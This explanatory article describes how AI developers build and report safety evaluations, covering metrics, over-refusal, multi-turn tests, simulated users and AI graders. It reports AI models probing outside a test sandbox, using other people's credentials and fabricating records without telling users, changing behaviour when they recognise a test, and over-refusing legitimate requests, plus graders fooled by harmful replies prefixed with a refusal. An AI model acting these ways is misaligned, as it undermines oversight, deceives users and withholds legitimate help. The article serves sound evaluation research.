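# How AI developers design safety evaluations and report the results

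## What a safety evaluation is and who reads the results

A safety evaluation is a repeatable test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system does harm, could do harm, or has safeguards that prevent harm. The companies that build the largest AI models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, run these tests while they train a model and before they release it. A model is the trained program that produces text, computer code or actions. ChatGPT and Claude are products that run on models. Researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR explained in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

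The results help a company decide whether to release a model, which protections to ship with it and what to work on in the next round of training. Companies also base much of what they tell the public about safety on these results. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

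### The parts of one evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot will explain how to make a poisonous gas. Staff write 200 requests, called test items, some blunt and some presented as fiction or homework. They should also include harmless requests on similar topics, such as which cleaning products a household should keep apart, because otherwise a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Declining a request that the model should have answered is called over-refusal, and Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to count both over-refusal and harm as failures.

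The developer also chooses the model version, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's first message), the tools the model may use and how much text it may produce. These settings can change the results considerably. In November 2026 Anthropic published Siren, a test for agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with tools). Siren gives the agent a routine job inside a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and leaves something useful just outside. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models reached, tried to reach or looked outside the sandbox 21 to 32 per cent of the time. When the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2 per cent or less, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). Readers need both figures to understand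 how these agents behave.

Software has to deliver the items, supply the tools and record what happens. A short script is enough for the poisonous-gas questions. Testing an agent may require simulating a whole workplace, with files and programs that respond plausibly, and the model may notice if the simulation is clumsy. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that spot inconsistencies in tool responses and realize that the environment is artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it matters because a model may behave differently once it knows it is being tested.

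The grader is the person, program or AI model that marks each response. Anthropic explained in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that it uses Claude models to grade Claude's responses, with human review as a further check. The grader needs a rule for awkward cases, such as a response in the gas example that starts with a refusal but then gives half the recipe.

A metric turns the marks into a number, and developers can choose between different metrics. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, a rule quoted in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. A model that scores 10 per cent on single tries would have about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing under this rule, if the tries are independent. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI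 research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

The last element is the pass mark, the value at which a result counts as good enough. Someone has to set it, preferably before seeing the score, because the test itself does not determine it. If the chatbot gives a harmful answer to 6 of the 200 requests, its failure rate is 3 per cent, and whether that is tolerable depends on what the six answers contain.

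### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best. In the poisonous gas example, it tests whether the model can describe the procedure and correct a beginner's mistakes. Refusals can hide this ability, so testers work around them and use prompting, tools or further training to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation.

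A propensity evaluation tests what the model tends to do in a given situation, for instance whether it explains the procedure when an ordinary user asks. A safeguard evaluation tests how well refusals, filters and monitoring stop misuse. For example, testers might check whether a filter cuts off an answer that the model has started to give. A single score could not describe a model that knows the procedure perfectly, declines to explain it nearly every time, and has a filter that misses half of the explanations it does give. The categories overlap a little, since a refusal that the developer trained into the model is both a tendency and a safeguard.

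*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested chemistry in two of these ways. On questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, phrased innocently to avoid setting off safety filters, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70 to 75 per cent correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45 per cent. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and GPT-4o complied with half of them. The models are old, but the method still illustrates the difference between knowledge and compliance. Like any outsiders, the researchers could not test the models without their protections, so the compliance rate reflects both the model's own tendency to comply and the effect of its filters.

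The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures AI models' hacking ability on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved one range in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one in 3 of 10. AISI also runs shorter cyber tasks with a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). It warns that results under this cap understate what recent models can do.

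*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested the propensity of four models to sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. A test of skill cannot show whether a model would do this.

Safeguard results take a different form, because a safeguard can both miss harmful conversations and flag harmless ones. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger automated classifier had flagged as potentially harmful. Its false-positive rate was 1 per cent, or about 100 of every 10,000 harmless conversations. The 78 per cent measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it does not account for misuse that both systems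 miss.

Developers disagree about which of these tests count as "safety evaluations". In its guidance of November 2026, Anthropic reserves "safety eval" for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to tests of specific capabilities. Anthropic had used the term more loosely in February 2026, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 listed tests of safeguards, honesty and users' wellbeing among its "safety evaluations".

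Safety frameworks, by contrast, emphasize capabilities. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to safeguards and decisions, and a threshold is the level at which the policy calls for a stated response. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI likewise has developers define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, with propensities as an optional addition, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) refers to capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer can therefore announce a good "safety" score in Anthropic's narrow sense while its own framework relies on different tests. The broad sense, which includes all three kinds, suits release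 decisions better.

### Red teaming and uplift studies

A fixed test finds only the failures that its writers thought of. In red teaming, people or other AI models look for other failures by deliberately trying to make the system misbehave, changing their approach as they learn. In an early exercise described in *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, who learned to get around the model's refusals through an interface without the usual monitoring. OpenAI now gives some of this work to AI agents, which alter a task, watch what the model does and adapt the next attempt. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

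A finding of this sort proves that a failure can happen, but it gives little idea of how often an ordinary user would encounter it, because the searchers tried hard to produce it. That is a reason to turn findings into fixed tests, as both companies do.

An uplift study measures how much access to a model helps people complete a task. Researchers give one group the model and a comparable group only ordinary tools, set both the same task and compare the results. If 30 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second complete it, the uplift is ten percentage points. The result depends heavily on what counts as ordinary tools. OpenAI's framework, as excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's uses a baseline without generative AI. Against such baselines, a model can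 show large uplift even if it is barely more helpful than last year's model.

### From a result to a release, and to its readers

In Anthropic's biology testing of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it released in the autumn of 2026, participants worked with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders rated the reports they submitted and estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the rare earths scenario, 14 of 16 said the same. These are judgements about how people would have done without the model, which are weaker evidence than an uplift study with a comparison group. However, no report had yet scored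 above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed CB-2, the second biology threshold in its framework. It released the model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic included the exercise in the system card, the report on a model's testing and safeguards that a developer publishes with its release (some developers say "model card"). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the card and agreed with the decision, but he wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

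Developers often have options between releasing a model and withholding it. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that developers test a model, make fixes and test again before deciding. When Anthropic found that a tool for operating computers could help spammers, it built new detection methods before launch. In April 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the model was skilled at finding exploitable software flaws, and gave cybersecurity firms access instead, as thezvi recounted in *Claude Mythos*. It later released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, with filters that about 5 per cent of a user's natural queries trigger, according to an estimate in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

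The system card for that release ran to 319 pages, mostly about one model. A risk report is a periodic document that covers several of a developer's models and makes a case for how much risk they pose. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report goes through each type of risk, how harm could come about, and the models concerned.

Regulators read evaluation results to find out whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and whether the developer is following its own framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow. Customers want to know whether the model will behave well on their own tasks, and Anthropic's *Create strong empirical evaluations* advises them to build tests that mirror those tasks. Journalists look for what has changed and whether the public should worry. For example, Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails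 as models grow more capable* highlighted a risk report's finding that models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour.

Researchers want to know what the developer measured and which claims the measurement supports. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) draws both questions from her training as a biochemist. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) raises similar questions about the Mythos 5.2 card. An AI judge had scored each test transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model believed it was being tested and acted on that belief, and 43 per cent scored 6 or higher. But cheema objected that the card gave little information on whether the belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

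Developers do not share some of the evidence directly with any of these readers, because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as Anthropic's reason for granting a team from METR employee-like access in October 2026. METR is to publish the results of its risk assessments.

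## Choosing what to measure

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Batalis gives an example from laboratory biology, in which a paper finds less of a protein in treated cells than in untreated cells and reports that the treatment suppresses the protein's production. But the treated cells may produce as much as before and break it down faster, in which case the conclusion would be wrong even though the measurement was accurate.

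Developers run into the same trouble when they count refusals. The refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines, is attractive because refusals are easy to recognise. But Anthropic wants safety evaluations to measure whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. A refusal sometimes makes harm more likely. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the journalist Ryan quotes the company's view that declining to engage with a user in crisis is a failure, since that person may need support and directions to human help.

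### Two kinds of error

Suppose a developer tests two models on 500 harmful requests and 500 legitimate requests on equally sensitive subjects, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. Model A refuses all 1,000. Model B refuses 485 of the harmful requests and 20 of the legitimate ones. A developer who looked only at the refusal rate on harmful requests would choose Model A, because its rate is 100 per cent and Model B's is 97 per cent, even though Model A also refuses every legitimate request.

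Model A ranks above Model B on harmful compliance alone, but below it when over-refusal is also counted. Model A complies with no harmful requests but refuses every harmless one, so its two error rates average 50 per cent. Model B complies with 3 per cent of harmful requests and refuses 4 per cent of harmless ones, an average of 3.5 per cent.

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes how the company misread scores on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. Scores range from −1 (strong bias against stereotypes) to 1 (strong bias in their favour). Some Claude models scored exactly 0, and staff were optimistic until one of BBQ's main developers, who worked at the company, asked whether the models were answering the questions, and it turned out that they weren't. OpenAI saw a similar pattern when it tested Claude models for hallucination, the invention of facts.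 The models refused as many as 70 per cent of the questions, so they made fewer false statements but were also less useful.

Averaging the two error rates is better than ignoring one of them, but a plain average gives a harmful answer the same weight as a needless refusal. If *h* is the harmful-compliance rate, *r* is the over-refusal rate, and *k* is the number of needless refusals that would do as much damage as one harmful answer, the weighted error is (*kh* + *r*) / (*k* + 1). The table adds a more cautious Model C, which answers 2 harmful requests and refuses 60 legitimate ones.

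| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, of 500 | 0 (0%) | 15 (3%) | 2 (0.4%) |
| Legitimate requests refused, of 500 | 500 (100%) | 20 (4%) | 60 (12%) |
| Average error, equal weights (*k* = 1) | 50% | 3.5% | 6.2% |
| Average error, harmful answers weighted 10 to 1 (*k* = 10) | 9.1% | 3.1% | 1.5% |

Model B beats Model C when the weight *k* is below about 3 and loses when *k* is higher. If *k* exceeds 32, even Model A beats Model B. Staff who choose *k* after seeing the results can therefore determine which model wins. In 2023 Anthropic asked what numerical value would make a model sufficiently helpful and harmless, but offered no answer. The answer can't be calculated from a formula, because the weight is a judgement about how bad each error is.

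The test's even split between harmful and legitimate requests can also mislead, because real traffic may have a very different mix. Suppose that only one sensitive request in 1,000 is harmful. In a million such requests, Model B would give 30 harmful answers and Model C would give 4, but Model C would refuse about 80,000 more legitimate requests. That is roughly 3,000 extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented. This could be a good trade if the harmful answers would help someone make a nerve agent, and a very bad one if they are merely rude.

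### Severity and partial answers

An overall failure rate can improve while the worst failures increase. Suppose a test contains 500 harmful requests, 100 of them severe. One model answers 15 mild requests and no severe ones, and its successor answers 4 mild and 8 severe. The overall failure rate falls from 3 to 2.4 per cent, while the rate on severe requests rises from 0 to 8 per cent. A developer that sets a separate limit for severe requests would catch the change. For this reason Anthropic, in the wellbeing guidance it published in August 2026, asks researchers to include cases of differing severity, record the level of each, and be able to report results separately for each level.

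Some requests are neither clearly harmful nor clearly benign. Anthropic sorted its single-message tests on suicide and self-harm into clearly concerning requests, benign ones and ambiguous ones, where the user might be writing fiction, doing research or hinting at distress. Test designers have to decide what a good answer to an ambiguous request would contain, because neither always refusing nor always complying would be right.

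OpenAI changed its training of GPT-5 partly to deal with such cases. It had previously trained models to judge whether a request was acceptable and then answer or refuse. The newer method, "safe completion", focuses training on whether the output is safe. OpenAI illustrates the change with a request for instructions on lighting fireworks. Its older o3 model treated the request as benign and complied in full. GPT-5 explained why it could not fully comply, referred the user to the manuals, and offered a checklist of specifications to request from the vendor and a circuit template without numbers.

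Evaluators cannot score GPT-5's answer by counting refusals, because it partly refuses and partly helps. A grader would have to judge whether the details it gives are dangerous and whether the rest is useful. If the person asking was a qualified display technician, withholding the numbers was a mild over-refusal, which a test that checks only for unsafe output would miss.

### Stating the question first

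The first item in Anthropic's wellbeing guidance is a clearly defined construct: researchers should state exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, why it matters, and where the evidence has gaps. "Is the model safe on self-harm?" is too vague to test, but researchers can measure how often the model describes a method to an adult who has said that they are suicidal. Whether the model notices indirect signs of distress is a separate question that needs different prompts.

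Some harms involve no bad intent. One of Anthropic's examples is a user who wants to know the appropriate dose of a drug. The danger may be a confident wrong answer, so developers learn little from counting refusals and have to measure accuracy and suitable caution.

Anthropic recommends breaking a complex judgement into parts and marking each part pass or fail. For a conversation with a suicidal user, one mark could record whether the response withheld details of a method, and another whether it directed the person to human help. With a single score out of ten, a model that failed only the first part and a model that failed only the second could both get a 6.

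The company's November 2026 advice separates observational tests from causal ones, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. An observational test describes how a model behaves, while a causal test shows whether a particular intervention changed that behaviour. For a causal test, the developer has to compare results with and without the intervention while keeping everything else the same, including the model, prompts, tools and grader. One example is running Siren with and without a description of the sandbox in the system prompt.

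Comparing two releases of a product may not show what caused a difference between them. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had helped achieve a 65 to 80 per cent reduction in ChatGPT responses that fell short of the company's standards. The published tests compared the default model of 15 August with the version launched on 3 October. They can show that the later version did better on those tests, but they cannot isolate the experts' contribution if OpenAI changed anything else in those seven weeks.

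Domain experts also matter for the tests themselves. Anthropic suggests psychologists, biologists or political scientists, depending on the risk. According to Ryan, technical researchers work out how to sample and score responses, while domain experts identify realistic risks and decide which responses are appropriate. The experts' judgement is most useful for responses near the border between pass and fail. A general software engineer can recognise a bomb recipe, but may not know which details in an answer about eating disorders would encourage a patient to eat less.

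Developing and running a good evaluation takes a long time. According to Anthropic's 2023 account, eight people spent about two person-years, spread over six months, developing BBQ. Anthropic then spent months comparing BBQ with similar tests before it trusted the measure, and one of its best engineers needed an uninterrupted week to get it running. For national security risks, Anthropic sometimes needed testers with security clearances, who could not always tell the company what they had found. These difficulties help explain the appeal of quickly counting refusals, but they don't make that count a more valid measure.

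Badly chosen prompts can spoil an evaluation even when its question is well defined. Anthropic warns against scenarios chosen for shock value, prompts that do not correspond to a defined harm, tests so easy that all the leading models do well, and scores that shift with superficial changes. In 2023 it found that relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could change a model's accuracy on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, by about 5 per cent, so a difference of that size between two models' safety scores could come from formatting alone.

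### Testing the product that the claim is about

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, added that the problem grows as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several interacting agents, because each step brings more sources of variation.

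A developer can test the product in which the risk arises. A chatbot app has a system prompt and may have filters, memory and age checks. Another company's software may use the same model through an application programming interface (API) without some of these. Anthropic advises researchers not to use the API to measure risk in a consumer chatbot, or a chatbot to measure risk in technical work with a tool such as Claude Code, its coding agent.

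The format of the input alone can affect a model's results. When Stanford researchers tested many companies' models with a common set of tests called HELM, they prompted all of them consistently. Anthropic had trained its models of that time on a particular dialogue format, and they sometimes gave uncharacteristic answers without it. Anthropic concluded that HELM gave a misleading impression of Claude. The researchers had good reason to treat every model alike, but they tested Claude in a setup its users would not normally have encountered.

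Developers sometimes test the model apart from the product. Anthropic ran the self-harm tests described above without Claude's system prompt, to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. This is sensible for a claim about the model, but the results don't show how the Claude app responds to a distressed user, because the app adds instructions that may improve or worsen the answer.

Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested the consumer product and found a weakness that tests of isolated messages could not reveal. Claude refused harmful content when it had the context, but testers who had shared signs of suicidal thoughts in one chat could open a new one and still receive detailed information about harmful substances. Users could also edit or delete the background profile that Claude kept on them, so a teenager could remove the facts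 that made its answers more careful. The model might have behaved reasonably within each chat, but the problem was in what the product carried over from one chat to the next.

Language and place affect external validity too. Slang, coded terms, cultural norms and the right crisis line vary by region, so a good result on American English prompts is weak evidence of how the model will perform for users in Brazil. Anthropic recommends including these variations in the test, along with images, audio or documents where the risk involves them.

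### Conversations with a simulated user

Most of the tests discussed so far use one message and one response. People who want harmful help often work up to their request gradually, and a model that responds well to the first message may provide that help by the fifth. In a multi-turn test, the tester examines a whole conversation, where each turn is a user message and the model's response.

Anthropic's example is a romance scam, in which a criminal pretends to love a victim to get their money. The user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. He might first ask where widowed people meet, then how to write a profile that inspires trust, and later how to tell whether a match has savings. Each question could come from a well-meaning relative, so a grader who saw only one would have no reason to object, even though together they describe a search for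 lonely people with money.

Anthropic has another AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes, because user messages written in advance may make no sense after the model's actual answers. The conversation can develop differently each time, so testers need to run it repeatedly.

Under Anthropic's rule, one inappropriate response at any point fails the whole conversation. This makes sense for dangerous information, because a refusal at turn eight does not take back what the model revealed at turn seven. The rule also makes scores depend on the length of the conversation. If a model has an independent 2 per cent chance of failing at each turn, its chance of failing at least once is about 10 per cent in five turns and about 18 per cent in ten (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Readers need to know how long the conversations were before comparing their scores.

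Turns are not independent, however, because the model reads the earlier conversation. A model that has recognised the scam may stay cautious until the end, and one that has helped may continue to help. Failures would then cluster in a few conversations. Suppose that one conversation in ten is difficult, with a 20 per cent chance of failure at each turn, and that the model never fails in the other nine. The average failure rate is still 2 per cent per turn, but only about 9 per cent of conversations contain a failure.

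Gradual escalation has the opposite effect. Suppose the 2 per cent figure comes from first messages only, and the risk rises by one percentage point with each turn until it reaches 11 per cent at the tenth. About 49 per cent of ten-turn conversations would then contain a failure. Because the same single-message result can go with very different conversation results, the developer has to run full conversations to measure how often they contain a failure.

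Anthropic's suicide and self-harm evaluations showed much larger differences between models in multi-turn conversations than on single messages. On single messages involving clear risk, four Claude models responded appropriately between 97.2 and 99.3 per cent of the time, so Claude Opus 4.1 looked nearly as good as its successor, Opus 4.5. In multi-turn conversations, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 78 per cent and Opus 4.1 56 per cent. The two tests used different situations, so conversation length does not explain the whole gap.

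Under the one-failure rule, a model that makes one clumsy remark gets the same mark as a model that helps plan the entire scam. Graders could fix this by recording the severity level of the worst response in each conversation, as well as whether the conversation failed.

### Whether simulated users resemble real ones

An AI model playing a suicidal teenager may write in longer and tidier sentences than a real teenager, reveal its intentions too early or give up too easily. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) object that existing tests of mental health safety rely mainly on small sets of simulated prompts, and that nobody knows how closely these match the language of real users. They used 20,000 real conversations instead. Four of the six authors work at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot, so they have a commercial interest in how people judge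 such products. The objection is still sound, because a model could pass every simulated conversation and yet fail to recognize distress that real users express in ways the simulator never produces.

Anthropic largely concedes the point. In its guidance, it describes simulated users as useful but imperfect, and asks researchers to say how the simulation may differ from real behaviour and to check it against real usage where possible. The case for keeping simulations is that real conversations don't cover everything either. OpenAI notes that some serious failures are too rare to appear in routine traffic, or too consequential to risk in a live product. Users and their tasks also change over time, which makes it hard to compare this year's model with last year's. And a developer cannot observe real users of a model before releasing it.

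A compromise is to take a real conversation, remove identifying details, and have a new model continue it from some point in the middle. OpenAI does this, and when testing agents, it has another model simulate the tools' responses. The user's messages are real, but they were replies to an older model. The user also can't react to the new model's answer, so testers who want to continue the conversation beyond that answer still need a simulated user.

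Anthropic tried a similar method with older conversations about suicide and self-harm. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73 per cent and Opus 4.1 36 per cent. These rates differ from those in the multi-turn test, by 20 percentage points for Opus 4.1, but the models rank in the same order. OpenAI found a similar pattern in a study of whether agents respect warnings. Models that often reasoned about being in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases, but models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. On this limited evidence, artificial tests are more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often failures will occur in real use.

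### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind test content

OpenAI scores unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals separately. Its metric "not_unsafe" records whether a response avoided output that OpenAI's policies forbid, and "not_overrefuse" records whether the model complied with a benign request. OpenAI has applied both metrics to a standard set of prompts and a harder one, with further breakdowns for the more severe categories.

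OpenAI later introduced Production Benchmarks, a more difficult set with conversations that it describes as representative of challenging examples from real use. In the GPT-5.1 system card, from November 2025, OpenAI explained that these offline tests are close to a worst case. They typically consist of very long conversations in which earlier models have already behaved badly, and the new model has to recover. So a 5 per cent failure rate on this set does not mean that 5 per cent of ChatGPT conversations go wrong. To estimate how common a problem is, OpenAI measures live traffic after release.

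This design gives every model the same fixed history, which makes comparison easier, but a careful model might never have got into that situation. Anthropic instead uses a live simulated user, so the model's own early answers shape what follows. OpenAI now uses both designs. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) added mental health tests with adversarial user simulations. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, lists those tests alongside multi-turn jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals), tests for users under 18 and a check on cases that users had flagged.

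The balance between the two errors still changes from release to release. OpenAI wrote in its card for GPT-6.2 that it adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi welcomed this passage as plain reporting. Stricter boundaries can also make models refuse legitimate biologists and security engineers, so readers need the over-refusal figure to judge the change.

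Google DeepMind combines automated safety tests with manual red teaming by specialist teams, according to Business Standard. In its documentation for Gemini models, it reports content safety separately from advanced capabilities. OpenAI's approach is broadly similar, but the two companies' pass rates are not comparable because each company chooses its own prompts and grades the answers against its own policies.

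## Grading answers and allowing for error

A developer can choose good test items and still publish a wrong failure rate, because graders make mistakes and any set of items is only a sample. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises developers to grade with code where they can, to grade with AI models where the task needs more flexibility, and to use people mainly to check the AI models' grading.

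### Rules and people

A rule-based grader is a program that checks a fixed condition, such as whether a file exists or a phrase appears. It is fast, cheap to run, and always gives the same output the same mark. It suits tests of agents because it can check what an agent did rather than what it claims to have done. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the program can look for the reservation in the airline's database. Similarly, a safety test can check whether an agent opened a file without permission.

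Fixed rules are a poor way to grade written answers. A program that searches for "I can't help with that" will pass a response that opens with those words and then gives harmful instructions. It will also fail a tactful refusal worded in a way nobody anticipated.

Graders can also mishandle numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that randomness made some tasks impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and ran the model in less restrictive software, it scored 95 per cent. The software change may account for some of that rise. METR found a subtler mistake in its own tests. The instructions for several tasks were to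 reach a certain score, but the grader required the model to exceed it, which put models that followed the instructions at a disadvantage to those that ignored them.

Human graders understand tactful refusals, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. The smaller the panel of graders, the more its verdict depends on who happens to be on it. If 30 per cent of qualified raters would call a response harmful, a panel of three deciding by majority vote will call it harmful about 22 per cent of the time, and a panel of eleven about 8 per cent.

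Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated thousands of ways to divide a rating budget, as The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* recounts. They found that reliable comparisons generally need more than ten raters per item, rather than the usual three to five. About 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if researchers divide them well. A developer that wants only the majority verdict should use many items with few raters on each, while one that wants to know how far people disagree needs fewer items and more raters on each.

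### AI graders

A large test can produce more responses than a company's experts could read, so developers use AI to grade most of them. These AI graders, or "LLM judges", grade each response against written criteria. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind a chatbot.

The grading criteria can change the result even when the grader makes no mistakes. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), researchers told their AI graders to treat incoherent or nonsensical answers as safe. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of African languages, does not accept incoherence as evidence of safe behaviour. A model that produces gibberish in Yoruba would therefore count as safe under the first rule but not the second.

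In advice reported by Business Standard in November 2026, Anthropic warned that AI graders may overlook harmful information, favour longer responses and prefer models from their own company. They may also rate a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning. OpenAI's guidance also mentions the preference for length. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) suggests a reason for some of these errors: models usually apologise when they refuse an unsafe request, so an apology is a good clue that a response is safe, and a grader can come to rely on it instead of reading the rest.

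*Style Over Substance* (2026) measured how much such clues matter. The researchers took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, added various wrappers that left the original text unchanged, and gave the wrapped versions to eight AI graders. Most graders changed few of their verdicts. But when the researchers put "I can't help with that" in front of a harmful reply, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9 per cent of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". When it graded the same reply twice, its verdict changed 0.5 per cent of the time. Claude changed only 0.4 per cent of its verdicts. Llama Guard 4, a model built to filter unsafe content, missed 12.3 per cent of harmful replies when an opening line presented them as part of an educational course.

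An error of this size can make a model appear safer when it is just as harmful. Suppose a model gives 50 harmful answers in 1,000, and the grader flags all of them. After retraining, the model opens each harmful answer with a polite refusal and then helps as before. A grader with GPT-4o-mini's weakness would flag about 40, and the developer could report a 20 per cent reduction in harm.

Asking the same grader several times does not solve this, because it makes the same mistake each time. With three votes per reply, GPT-4o-mini still changed 18.2 per cent of its verdicts. Repetition helps with random variation, though. Scale's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance for Reliable Enterprise Evals* reports that the results of identical tests varied by as much as 10 to 15 per cent from one day to the next, and that a panel of three graders with slightly different prompts made them steadier. Scale sells evaluation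 services, and the figures come from its own experiments.

Researchers can guard against a grader's leniency towards related models by using another company's model. In its wellbeing guidance, Anthropic lists a model that "grades itself or its relatives" among the common faults of evaluations, and suggests that researchers consider a different model for scoring. Anthropic has nonetheless used Claude models to grade other Claude models. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of its testing of Claude Mythos Preview, the company had previously used a version of the preceding model to avoid self-grading. For Mythos Preview it used both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself, and found no evidence that the new model favoured itself. Comparing the two graders could show whether Mythos Preview graded itself more leniently than Opus 4.6 did, but not whether both were too lenient towards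 Claude models in general.

Graders are also more reliable on some subjects than others. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found AI graders unreliable at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at spotting overt harm such as violence. Different graders often disagreed about the same response. Sometimes a grader gives no verdict. When the *AfriGuard* researchers tested candidate graders, up to 70 per cent of judgements on unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked because the graders' own safety training interfered. If a developer drops those items, the evaluation loses the unsafe prompts it most needs to cover, while counting them as passes makes the model look safer than it is.

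Developers can reduce some of these errors by writing detailed criteria, using a separate grader for each criterion and letting graders answer "Unknown". They still need to find out how many errors remain.

### Checking a grader against experts

A developer validates an AI grader by having experts mark a sample of the same responses without seeing the grader's verdicts, then comparing the two sets of verdicts. Anthropic advises researchers to report the agreement between them. But agreement alone is a poor measure when failures are rare, because a grader that passes every response can still agree with the experts nearly all the time.

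Sensitivity and specificity are more useful than the rate of agreement with experts. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. If a model fails on 26 of 1,000 responses, a grader with 80 per cent sensitivity and 97 per cent specificity catches about 21 of the failures and wrongly flags about 29 of the 974 acceptable responses, so it agrees with the experts 96.6 per cent of the time. A grader that passes every response agrees with them 97.4 per cent of the time, even though it misses all 26 failures.

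Researchers can avoid this problem by including equal numbers of good and bad responses in the check, but the agreement figure is then hard to apply to a real test. *When Safety Speaks a Language* compared its graders with human labels on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per language, and found about 94 per cent agreement on average. On such a balanced sample, a grader could reach 94 per cent by missing 12 per cent of harmful responses and flagging no harmless ones, or by catching every harmful response and wrongly flagging 12 per cent of harmless ones. If a model's true failure rate was 1 per cent, the first grader would report about 0.9 per cent and the second about 13 per cent.

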